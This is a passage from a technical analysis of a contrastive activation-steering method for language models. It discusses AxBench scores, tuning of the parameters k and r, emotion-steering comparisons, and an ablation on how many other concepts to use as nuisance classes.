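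The researchers tuned $k$ and $r$ for each concept, an advantage that a plain difference of means doesn't have. With $k = 32$ and $r = 1$ throughout, the method still beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 settings. Human ratings of 296 AxBench responses put the methods in the same order as the automatic judge did. Projection improved the mean-centred direction by 0.17 to 0.19 points on AxBench's 0-to-2 scale, so the gains didn't come from centring alone.

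The baselines included the difference of means, the target's own principal components and several methods that transform or rotate activations, but not neutral projection, which deletes the main axes of neutral text. The emotion results therefore don't show that the contrastive method would beat the recipe of Sofroniew and colleagues.

The results also don't show that the benefit always came from suppressing shared variation. Tuning chose $r = 0$ for 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model, including anger and contempt in Llama. With $r = 0$, the method ignores the other classes when choosing axes and keeps those with the most scatter in the target class. In these cases, it may have helped by discarding thousands of low-variance axes that held mostly sampling error. Or tuning may have chosen $r = 0$ because the other emotions were poor nuisance classes. They differ from one another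 in pleasantness, so a large $r$ can penalize an axis for tracking pleasantness, even though pleasantness is part of what defines joy or anger.

### Neutral text alone or other concepts too?

One ablation comes close to testing whether neutral text is enough. On 20 AxBench concepts, the researchers varied the number of other concepts used as nuisance classes from 0 to 50, drawing them from a separate pool of 470. With none, the only comparison class was concept-free text. Adding 5 to 10 concepts markedly improved results. The average score was 0.811 with 10 concepts and 0.814 with 20, then declined with 50.

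A neutral corpus may therefore miss variation found in texts about other concepts. Texts about fishing, dog training and drug regulation differ in vocabulary and subject in ways that neutral texts may not. But each added concept also changed the overall average from which the method measures the target's displacement, so better centring could explain part of the improvement. Sofroniew and colleagues already centre on the average of 171 emotions, so they might gain less from adding concepts. One could separate the two effects by keeping the average fixed and adding the new concepts only to the nuisance scatter.
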